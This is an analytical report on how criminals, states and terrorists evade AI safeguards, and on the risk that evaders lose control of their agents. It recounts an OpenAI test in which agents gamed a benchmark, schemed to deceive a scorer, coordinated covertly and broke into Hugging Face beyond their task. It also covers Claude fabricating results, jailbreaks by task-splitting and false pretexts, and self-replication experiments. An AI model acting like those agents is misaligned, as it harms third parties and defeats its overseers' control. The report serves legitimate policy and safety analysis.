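These categories overlap. North Korea steals money, as criminal gangs do, and some of the people who spy or build weapons for states are students or freelancers.

### Why a constraint creates a motive

Suppose that an actor would gain U from an unconstrained system and B from a lawful one. Evasion costs C, and there is a probability p of a punishment that the actor values at F. Evasion pays when

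U − B > C + pF.

People have a reason to evade a constraint when the value of what it blocks exceeds the cost of evading plus the expected cost of punishment. A bookshop loses nothing when a model refuses to discuss nerve agents, so it has no reason to evade that constraint. A fraudster who could earn $30,000 with a model that breaks into shops, and $2,000 with one that refuses, would gain $28,000 by evading. If evading costs $5,000 and carries a 2% risk of a punishment the fraudster would pay $500,000 to avoid, the total expected cost is $5,000 plus $10,000, which is less than the gain.

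The regulator can raise C or p, or it can lower U. If the only unconstrained model available is a poor one that would earn the fraudster $15,000, the motive falls to $13,000 and the fraudster is better off staying lawful.

What a military gains by evading a rule also depends on what its enemy does. An army may accept that a person must approve each strike until it suspects that its opponent has dropped the rule and fires sooner. It may also fear that the enemy could trigger a compulsory shutdown mechanism. Anthropic's September report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based researcher who used the company's Claude models to build software for choosing which air defences to jam or attack first. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic forbids weapons work, so the researcher could use Claude for this only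 by breaking its rules.

Constraints can also push people who may mean no harm towards evasion. In May 2026 Anthropic found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic does not sell. Some of the scientists had ties to military institutions. The platform's developers regarded the scientists as customers who disliked refusals, and built a feature that sent refused requests to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

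But the same report contains evidence that constraints reduce the help evaders get. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu used only Anthropic's weakest models for the work because filters on the stronger ones blocked it. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave mainly clerical help. The company is assessing its own filters, but its estimate fits the arithmetic above.

### Four routes to an unconstrained system

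1. Hosted accounts. The evader uses a lawful company's model while hiding who is asking or what the work is for. Almost anyone can afford this, including a lone criminal or a small terrorist cell, but the provider can watch the work and close the account.
2. Obtained weights. The evader downloads an open-weight model, or steals a closed one, and runs it without the provider. A competent criminal can manage a download. Stealing a frontier developer's weights is more plausibly a job for a state.
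3. Self-trained models. The evader trains a system from the start. Near the frontier only a rich state or company can do this, although a small model for one narrow task costs far less.
4. Friendly jurisdictions. The evader works in a country that will not enforce the rules, or buys from a supplier there. A criminal needs only an internet connection to buy abroad, whereas a terrorist group needs a government willing to shelter it. A state can be its own friendly jurisdiction.

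Evaders combine these routes. The researcher with the Taiwan scenario also ran a model on an internal network and connected the targeting software to it, so banning the Claude accounts would have slowed the project but might not have ended it. Assessors should therefore consider what each actor would do after losing a route.

### How the cases came to light

Most of the evidence comes from AI providers and security firms. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* argues that only AI vendors can see enough of how attackers use their models. That is roughly right for hosted models, but each vendor sees only its own customers. One of the larger samples consists of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026, so it excludes anyone who broke the rules without being caught.

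Google has a wider view. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, drew on use of Google's Gemini models and on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, the company's incident-response unit. But Google also sells protection. According to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), it introduced a security product called AI Threat Defense in response to the findings of its November report. Google may be right about the threat, but it has a reason to stress what is new and alarming. It does not always do so. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, Mandiant wrote in March that it did not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches.

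The finding that evaders mostly use commercial systems could be partly a result of where investigators are able to look. Much of the case for regulating lawful developers depends on that finding. Suppose that 100 evaders use hosted accounts and 100 run downloaded models, and that investigators catch 90 of the first group and one of the second. The public record would then contain 91 cases, 99% of them on hosted accounts, even though equal numbers of evaders used each route. These numbers are invented, but nobody knows the real detection rates.

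### Criminals

Most thieves want money quickly. Anthropic's September report covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals companies' data and demands payment for not publishing it. One intrusion went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Criminals also don't need much training. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a person with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

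The best public evidence on cost comes from Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge. In October 2026 he found about two dozen malicious projects running on copies of Cairn, an open-source program for coordinating agents, that users had left exposed on the internet. The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, a Reuters report, describes the most prolific user, a Chinese-speaking hacker who started on 25 September. Within about three weeks, the hacker's agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at more than 100, including those of the tractor maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins.

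The hacker specified the kind of target and some preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The agents did nearly everything else, typically taking about 23 hours for each successful break-in. Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 of model access, or $50 per success. That is about $4 for each site attempted. Only 8% of attempts succeeded, but at that cost the hacker could afford the failures.

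The evidence in this case is stronger than in most because Reuters identified victims by reviewing the hacker's records itself. It could not establish how much data the agents took, and the home appliance company SharkNinja said that its hacked site held only product support information. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* reports that the hacker appears to have wanted lasting access to shopping and payment systems, and stresses that the $5,000 cost is an estimate rather than a billed amount. The hacker's profit is unknown. The hacker seems to have used a mixture of DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models.

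On 16 November Google reported the first case it had seen of attackers using AI to find and exploit flaws "without a human in the loop". Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) explains that the evidence came from a server somebody had left open. It hosted a program called exploit_agent, which studied newly published security fixes, inferred what each had repaired, and attacked sites that had not yet installed them. The operator had connected it to both leading models and locally hosted ones (Kumari, *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*), so closing the accounts for the leading models would not have disabled it completely.

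The server also held stolen data, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. Google has not said who the operator was. A comment in Russian described the program as a pilot, and other users of such tools include both profit-seeking criminals and suspected Chinese spies, so classifying this case as crime is a guess.

Attacks that run without a person can still be unsophisticated. Google says these tools exploit simple flaws and work quickly rather than stealthily, leaving traces that make them easier to catch. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, followed a Chinese-speaking hacker who let a DeepSeek model choose and attack targets unsupervised, but the confirmed damage came from the hacker's manual work.

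Most flaws go unused. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google's finding that attackers had exploited about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. The number of exploited flaws is still rising, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. Google thinks AI may have contributed to the rise but has not shown how much.

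### States

A state has the money for every route, but the best-documented campaign used the cheapest one. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that the group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to target about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

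The operators told Claude they worked for security firms doing defensive tests, and divided the attack into pieces that each looked legitimate. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person worked for two to ten minutes.

In those minutes, people made the important decisions. They chose the targets, approved the step from scouting to attack, authorized the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. Forrester concluded that the campaign was not quite autonomous. The extent of the damage is unknown, according to *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the think tank IAPS.

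A government with its own hackers worked on an American company's computers, even though the company could watch, presumably because the model was better than any the group could run itself and being discovered would do little harm. Anthropic banned the accounts, alerted the authorities and published a report, but these steps would not hinder an intelligence service for long.

By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same way of working in every class of actor it investigated. One operation, aimed at roughly fifty organizations, involved two Chinese undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. People like them have careers and travel plans, so they may be easier to deter than the governments that benefit from their work.

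North Korea is the clearest example of state patience. Thieves took about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, probably the largest crypto theft ever. Two blockchain analysis firms had already blamed North Korea when the FBI did so two days after the theft. The FBI named the group TraderTraitor, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). The FBI (2025) had blamed the same group for taking about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit. President Trump told reporters "We don't know if it's North Korea", according to Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026), and the sister of North Korea's leader called the accusation a provocation. The attribution is well supported, but the FBI's public notice is not evidence tested in court.

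Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) traces the campaign to June, when an engineer installed a tampered program. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned his job and his colleagues' names. In September they gave another engineer two rounds of interviews for a fake job and got him to download infected code. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two more machines, and nine days later they emptied the wallets.

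People did most of the deceiving in this theft, and the AI tool belonged to the victim, so an approval rule for frontier models would probably not have prevented it. Although the theft is good evidence of how long a state will wait, it does little to show that North Korea runs forbidden AI systems.

The theft affects what North Korea could afford. *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (The Block, 2026) reports that Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion. That leaves roughly $3.5 billion, more than three times the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for a large frontier developer. The regime would still need chips and engineers to train a model, and it is thought to spend stolen cryptocurrency on nuclear weapons and missiles. But an assessment of whether a poor country could train its own model should include the money it can steal.

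### Terrorists

A model's refusal may hinder a terrorist group more than a gang, because a thief who can't get help with one crime tries another, while a group set on mass killing may need a particular skill it lacks. Punishment also deters terrorists less, since some expect to die. In the terms used above, F has little effect, so a regulator has to make evasion harder, make the available systems less useful, and find the plot before the attackers act.

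There is much less public evidence about terrorists than about thieves and spies. Anthropic's September report describes one possible case, a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's filters blocked many of the cell's requests but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the cell had built simulation tools that worked without Claude. One project's stated goal was a range above 2,000 km, which is closer to a government's ambitions than to a typical terrorist group's.

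The larger fear is that AI will help an amateur make a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues tested part of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks related to producing a virus with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The main measure was the share of participants who completed the core sequence of tasks, which was 5.2% with the models and 6.6% without them, a difference of about one person.

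This null result does not show that the models made no difference. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models making novices somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful. Very few people finished under either condition, so the trial could have missed a large effect. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 5% to 10%.

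The volunteers also had a laboratory and no need for secrecy. A terrorist would have to obtain materials without attracting attention, but might be more determined and have more time.

The models were from mid-2025. Anthropic says its own tests clearly put models from that year well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it "cannot make that same assurance" for its current models. It has restricted biology questions on the newer models. These restrictions turn away paying scientists, which suggests the company's warning is sincere, even though such a warning also advertises how capable the product is.

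The trial and the warning are consistent because Hong and colleagues studied beginners, while Anthropic is worried about trained users. The five biological cases in Anthropic's September report all involve working scientists, several of them on state-supported projects, and the company does not claim that they intended harm. Evidence that AI helps experts is therefore growing faster than evidence that it helps amateurs, which would rank state laboratories above terrorist cells in capability. A terrorist group that recruited one trained biologist would move up that ranking at once, and neither the trial nor the providers' records show how likely such recruitment is.

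## When an evader loses control of its own system

Russell expected many evaders to lose control of badly designed systems before their schemes could succeed, and he warned about the unintended harm. Threat assessments leave out this risk because they rank evaders by the harm they intend. A government that believes him has to prepare for accidents as well as attacks.

The warning rests on three premises:

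1. Evaders will run capable systems without tested constraints.
2. Such systems are likelier than constrained ones to escape their operators.
3. An escape could do more harm than the intended scheme.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a gang could run an unconstrained model that obeys every order. A system could also escape but stop at the first machine it reached, doing less harm than the fraud its owner had planned.

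Even a very unlikely escape can matter more than the crime. Suppose a fraud has a 50% chance of working and would cost its victims $1 million, so the expected harm is $500,000. If the system also has one chance in 10,000 of escaping and causing $10 billion of damage, the expected harm from an escape is $1 million, twice as much. The smaller the planned crime, the easier it is for an accident to outweigh it. An escape would have to do enormous damage to be worse than a terrorist plot to kill thousands of people.

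### Two programs that outran their makers

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anybody opening a file. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one on 2 November 1988. The federal appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991 said that he wanted to show how poor network security was, and that he designed the worm to use so little of each computer's time that nobody would notice it.

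For that to work, the worm had to avoid piling up copies on the same machine, so it checked each computer for an existing copy before installing itself. Morris saw that an administrator could keep the worm out by making a clean computer report that it already had a copy. He therefore programmed the worm to install itself one time in seven even when a computer reported having a copy.

Morris had badly underestimated how often the copies would check the same computer. A machine that received 70 checks would take on about ten extra copies, and each of those would check other machines, so the checks became more frequent. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed down or crashed. The usual estimate is about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time, but that was a rough guess. Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the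 worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late.

The worm ran exactly as Morris had written it. The one-in-seven rule, which he added to make the worm hard for other people to stop, also kept him from stopping it easily.

On 27 June 2017, hackers whom the US and British governments identify as Russian military intelligence distributed the NotPetya malware through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread automatically through the networks of companies with offices in Ukraine to the rest of the world. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million and the shipping company Maersk about $300 million. Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser at the time, later confirmed an estimate that the total damage exceeded $10 billion. NotPetya also spread back to Russia, where it hit the state oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz.

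A reader's comment on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security (2026), points out that a patch for the flaw NotPetya exploited had been available for months. Installing it did not always stop the infection, because NotPetya also stole passwords and used them to reach patched machines. Russia denies responsibility, and nobody outside the operation knows how far the attackers meant NotPetya to spread. They may have been happy to hurt foreign companies that did business in Ukraine. The infections in Russia are the best evidence that the attackers couldn't control where it went.

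Both cases support the claim that a system that escapes its owner's control can do more harm than the owner planned. They also suggest that features meant to defeat defenders, such as automatic spreading, can prevent the owner from controlling the system. An evader who builds an AI agent has the same reasons to want such features.

But an agent is harder to stop than a worm in some ways and easier in others. Morris's worm and NotPetya each had a fixed set of methods, so defenders could understand every copy by studying one, whereas an agent can try something else when a method fails. However, a worm is small enough to run on almost any computer, while a capable model needs expensive chips and a lot of storage. An agent that depends on a hosted model also stops when the provider closes the account.

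Researchers in Toronto have already removed that last dependency in a laboratory. On their group's website, cleverhans, they describe a prototype worm driven by an open-weight model on a single graphics processor. The worm generated a different attack for each device it encountered and ran on the computing power of the machines it had taken over. The group confined the worm to an isolated virtual network, so the experiment does not show how far such a worm would get against real defences.

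### JadePuffer's bungled extortion

JadePuffer is the nearest thing to a public case of an evader's agent wrecking its owner's scheme. The cloud security company Sysdig gave that name to an extortionist it observed in 2026. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, calls the attack the first documented case in which a language model ran a ransomware operation from start to finish. The agent broke into an exposed server, searched it for passwords and moved on to its real target, a separate database server. When one login failed, it found and fixed the fault within 31 seconds.

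The agent then encrypted 1,342 of the victim's configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. Its program generated a random key and displayed it once, but didn't save it or send it anywhere, so paying the ransom could not have restored the records. The agent went on to delete whole databases. According to a comment in its code, a backup existed on another server, but Clark found no evidence of one.

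Even the payment address may have been wrong. It matches an example used throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a live wallet, and Clark could not tell whether the extortionist owned it.

The agent had the database's administrator password, and Sysdig never saw the agent steal it, so a person had probably still chosen the target. Sysdig could not confirm this because it could not see the operator's instructions.

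Loss of control means that a system acts against its operator's wishes and the operator cannot readily stop it. JadePuffer doesn't clearly meet either condition. Its agent attacked a plausible victim and demanded money, as an extortionist would want, and nothing suggests that anyone tried to stop it. The agent was incompetent, because it destroyed what it was offering to sell back, but human extortionists have made the same mistake.

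The difference between incompetence and loss of control matters to a regulator, even if it makes no practical difference to the victim. Criminals have a reason to fix incompetence, because victims stop paying once they learn that payment restores nothing. Better engineering would make JadePuffer a more successful criminal tool, but an agent that its owner can't stop may become more dangerous as its abilities improve.

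The evidence for the case is also thin. Brandefense (2026), another security company, notes that only one vendor's researchers reported it and that no government agency or independent authority has confirmed it. Expel responds calmly in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), which is reasonable because Clark himself found nothing new in the individual techniques.

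### How OpenAI lost control of agents under test

The clearest case of agents acting against their operator's wishes involves OpenAI, a lawful and very well-funded company. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do at their best, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The model behind most of the activity was an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not plan to release.

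The test, ExploitGym, gave each agent a flaw in a piece of software and asked it to exploit that flaw. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, and some were probably impossible. Agents given such tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents that should have been working alone found each other through a shared store of software packages and turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there, and one agent gave others hundreds of assignments.

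Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the codes that counted as correct answers. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject any code obtained by cheating. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check.

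Fortune (2026) reported in July that a Hugging Face employee had concluded the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Later findings on motive are consistent with that, but the agents still ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access in under 13 hours. Wijk and colleagues also found that some agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway.

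OpenAI did not stop the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July for reasons the investigators could not explain, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, eleven days after agents first reached the internet in these tests, and linked it to the break-in on 20 July.

The first warnings came in late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over the package store. It took the store offline but resumed cyber tests two days later. Once OpenAI understood the problem, it shut down the model's workloads within days, although on 29 July it found one more version to shut down. It could have shut the model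 down at any point, but nobody had known that this was needed.

This makes it hard to clearly separate safe, lawful builders from reckless, rogue ones. OpenAI had security staff, monitoring tools and strong commercial reasons to avoid the incident. A gang or a small laboratory would have less of all these, but the largest known loss of control happened at a company that any regulator would consider a model applicant for approval.

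The incident also provides some of the best evidence that constraints work. OpenAI afterwards measured how often models compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get. These measures could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold cut would reduce a failure rate of one run in ten to one in 1,000, but a company handling a million such runs would still have 1,000 bad ones. An evader who removes the measures, or never builds them, is running something closer to the test configuration.

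OpenAI also found a cause in its training methods. Some training tasks were broken, and agents still earned a reward if they got round the problem by probing or breaking into systems outside their task. This behaviour therefore became more common as training went on. An evader who trained an agent on makeshift tasks would probably have the same problem and fewer people to notice it.

The hundredfold figure comes from preliminary experiments by OpenAI, which has a reputation to repair. Wijk and colleagues could not check it, because they and OpenAI had agreed to leave out of the investigation how well safeguards worked and how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Within those limits, their account of the agents' behaviour is unusually well documented. One investigator called the attack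 a major warning shot in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence.

### Tests of self-replication

Switching off the machine stops most runaway programs. This fails if the program has already installed copies of itself on other machines, so researchers test whether AI models can do that.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives results for 11 sets of tasks, such as passing an identity check and buying computing power. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at getting money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access.

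The tests cover the parts of replication separately, so a 60% success rate doesn't mean that 60% of attempts would produce a working copy. UK AISI treats failure on the tests as evidence that a model can't replicate, but doesn't treat success as proof that it can. If replication took five steps in a row and a model had a 60% chance of completing each, it would succeed in about 8% of attempts (0.6⁵). The institute thought that models of that time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of any model trying to replicate spontaneously.

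Newer models have since completed the whole process in a laboratory. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into deliberately weak servers and install a working copy of an open-weight model. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 attempts (81%). Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 2 of 36. Both are hosted models, so each was installing another developer's model rather than copying itself.

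Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, produced a working copy of itself in 16 of 48 attempts (33%), again excluding refusals. In one demonstration, it started in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next target. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

The servers were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw and no defensive software, and Air and colleagues supplied the addresses. The targets also needed expensive chips, which few machines on the internet have. The researchers think finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle in practice, but they did not test that step.

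The models were also following instructions, so their behavior is much better evidence that an evader could release a self-copying agent on purpose than that an agent would escape its owner unprompted. But an evader can still lose control of an agent it releases on purpose, as Morris did with his worm. The evader only has to order the agent to spread and then find that it can't recall the copies.

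A regulator can't assume that developers will make this test a condition of release. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the thresholds that trigger its stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not block a release.

### Reasons to doubt the warning

Criminals want tools that obey them, and a thief gains nothing from an agent that spends its time investigating how its work will be graded. The Chinese state group that Anthropic exposed in 2025 had people choose targets and approve each escalation, which is consistent with caring about control. There is little public evidence about how much ordinary criminals care about control.

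I think this objection is right about motives but overestimates the results. OpenAI also wanted obedient agents, and that wasn't enough to get them. A criminal also has a reason to fix only the failures that cost him money. If his agent brings in ransoms but also disables a hospital he had no interest in, most of the harm from that mistake falls on other people.

Crude systems are often weak, but they can also be highly capable. JadePuffer relied on known flaws and default passwords, some of them years old, and Google found that autonomous attack tools tend to leave obvious traces. A gang that trained its own model would probably end up with one too weak to escape, but it can instead download a lawful developer's model and remove only the restraints. UK AISI's report put open models only four to eight months behind closed ones in 2025.

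The best reason for optimism is that operators can cut off an agent's access or money. An agent on rented machines stops when nobody pays the rent, and Air and colleagues put the cost of running the larger Qwen model at $5 to $8 an hour. The operator, the cloud company and the model's provider may each be able to shut the agent down. Many of the criminal agents known so far could probably be stopped in these ways. An agent that runs an open-weight model on stolen computers could not, and emergency responders would have to find every copy.

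Evaders also can't easily ask for help. OpenAI called in a security company, contacted Hugging Face and reported the flaws in the package software to its maker. A gang that did the same would be confessing to a crime, and a state that had attacked an enemy would have to admit the attack. An anonymous warning like Morris's, which failed, is about the most that somebody in that position can do.

### Which premises hold for which evaders

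| | Runs capable systems without tested constraints | Likelier to lose control | Escape could be worse than the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals using hosted accounts | Partly, since some of the provider's safeguards remain | Slightly, because the provider can also stop the agent | Yes, but such an escape is unlikely |
| Criminals using downloaded models | Yes | Probably, above all if they order the agent to spread | Yes, since the planned harm is usually small |
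| Terrorists | Possibly, though few cases are public | Probably, if they lack specialists | Rarely, because the plan may already be mass killing |
| States | Yes, when they choose to | Less from lack of skill than from aggressive design | Yes, as NotPetya showed without AI |

The entries on losing control are the least certain. They rest on OpenAI's experiments, two worms that contained no AI, and the reasonable guess that people who skip safety work end up with less safe systems. No public case shows an AI agent continuing to act after a criminal tried to stop it. One well-investigated case would strengthen the warning considerably, as would a model copying itself onto properly defended machines without instructions.

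An independent experiment could weaken the claim that evaders lose control of their systems more often than anyone else. Researchers could give the same model the kind of work criminals give it, with and without the usual constraints, and count how often it went beyond its instructions. If the two rates were similar, there would be little reason to believe the claim.

A record of criminal campaigns without an escape would also count against the warning, but only if it were very long. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if investigators studied 3,000 independent campaigns and found no escape, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. In the earlier example, an escape rate of one in 10,000 was enough to outweigh the fraud, and ruling that out with the same confidence would take about 30,000 campaigns.

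A state may not act on the warning that reckless systems will hurt their owners, even if it is true. US prosecutors say that the military unit behind NotPetya went on to attack the computer systems of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Rosneft had said that it avoided serious consequences from NotPetya, so the damage in Russia may have been too small to change anybody's mind. A diplomat who gives a government this warning will need an example in which the owner was badly hurt.

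## Stopping misuse through accounts

An evader who uses a hosted model has to send every request to the provider's computers, so the provider can ask who the customer is, refuse requests, review earlier ones and close the account. Providers can build seven layers of defence, roughly in this order.

| Layer | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Check the customer | False names, banned people, customers in forbidden countries | Stolen identities, front companies, real people with bad intentions |
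| Train the model to refuse | Openly harmful requests | Lies about the purpose, and harmful jobs split into innocent pieces |
| Screen requests and answers | Dangerous subjects, even when the model would have helped | Harmful work that looks like ordinary programming |
| Watch patterns across accounts | Groups of accounts that share payment cards, networks or habits | Work spread over several providers |
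| Review alerts | Cases that need human judgement | Anything that raised no alert |
| Ban | The account and the work that depends on it | The person, who can open another |
| Share warnings | Evaders who move to another firm, and crimes that need the police | Firms that don't take part, and countries whose police won't help |

### From the identity check to the ban

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced automated identity checks for individuals who want fewer refusals on security work. The checks establish who customers are but not what they intend, so a student who freelances for an intelligence service could pass with a genuine passport. They still help, because a banned customer needs another person's identity to come back, not just another email address.

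A model trained to refuse harmful requests bases its refusals mainly on the current conversation. The Chinese state group that Anthropic exposed in 2025 exploited this by claiming to run defensive tests and giving Claude the attack in pieces. Providers therefore add classifiers, separate programs that read the requests and the answers. On Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top widely available model, classifiers block most biology research and high-risk security tasks such as writing exploits. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), an older Claude model answers the blocked request instead. A false alarm therefore does less harm, because an innocent customer still gets some help.

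Fable 5.1 seems to have blocked many harmless requests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. If the new filter stops everything dangerous that the old one stopped, and customers were asking for much the same things, then at least about 55% of the requests Fable 5.1 blocked were harmless. But the new filter may also block fewer requests because it misses more dangerous ones, and the claim of equal robustness is Anthropic's own.

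Providers block some harmless requests deliberately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a reported classifier bypass that unlocked one such task, which the company calls routine defensive work. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic then worked with the government to train a better classifier. Blocking tasks close to the dangerous ones gives the provider some warning before a bypass reaches anything serious, but it also stops honest security workers from using the model for some legitimate work.

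Software that compares accounts can detect misuse that a classifier reading one conversation can't, such as 40 accounts with the same payment card each requesting a fortieth of a job. It may also detect a firm collecting answers for distillation. The comparison works best with stored records. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, customers of the restricted Mythos models must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic is preparing a system that would monitor records held on the customer's own computers. Until that is ready, some approved security customers can keep their existing exemptions from storage, so Anthropic will not be able to review all past use of its most capable cyber model.

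Bans are weak by themselves. The operator of the platform for virologists returned within days of losing its accounts. The hacker who broke into more than 100 websites this autumn seems to have used both DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models, so each company could have seen only part of the campaign. Firms can reduce these problems by sharing the network addresses, payment details and working habits of customers they ban, and by giving records that identify a person to the police.

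Sharing warnings also spreads mistakes. If five providers act on one firm's wrong judgement, an innocent customer loses access to most of the best models at once. A warning should include the evidence, and the other firms should investigate for themselves rather than ban the customer automatically.

### Selling the most dangerous abilities only to vetted users

A hospital's security team and a criminal gang may want the same skill, and a filter that treats all customers alike must either block both or allow both. Providers have responded by vetting customers before giving them access to the most dangerous abilities. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic was giving only about 40 organizations its Mythos Preview model, while OpenAI wanted to make its tools widely available to defenders who passed increasingly strict checks.

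By September the two approaches looked more alike. Fortune (2026) reported that only a few partners would get the most advanced cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone but limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

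Anthropic has since released version 5.2 of both, although approved security teams can still apply for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two share an underlying model and that Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Using one model for both products saves money, but anyone who got past Fable's filters would have much of what Anthropic reserves for Mythos customers.

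OpenAI's programme for security work, Daybreak, now has two tiers above the standard service:

- Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking repairs. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply, as can companies and governments. It reduces refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol. It does so on GPT-6 Astra only inside an organization that also has Red approval, and it leaves the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with its standard safeguards.
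- Daybreak Red is for authorized attacks and controlled research on vulnerabilities. OpenAI accepts applications only from organizations. Red reduces refusals on both versions of Astra and gives access to specialized cyber models, but the strongest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a separate approval.

Applicants may have to describe their organization, its security skills and the work they plan. Approved customers are not allowed to resell access or build it into products for outsiders, though a separate programme lets chosen partners do so. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* adds that customers make legal declarations about their use, and that OpenAI planned to require hardware security keys for individual accounts from September, so a thief would need the physical key to log in.

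GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, has the tightest controls. OpenAI rates the model's cyber capabilities "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI checks whether the model's actions match the user's permissions, and that by default it accepts requests from other software only from approved networks.

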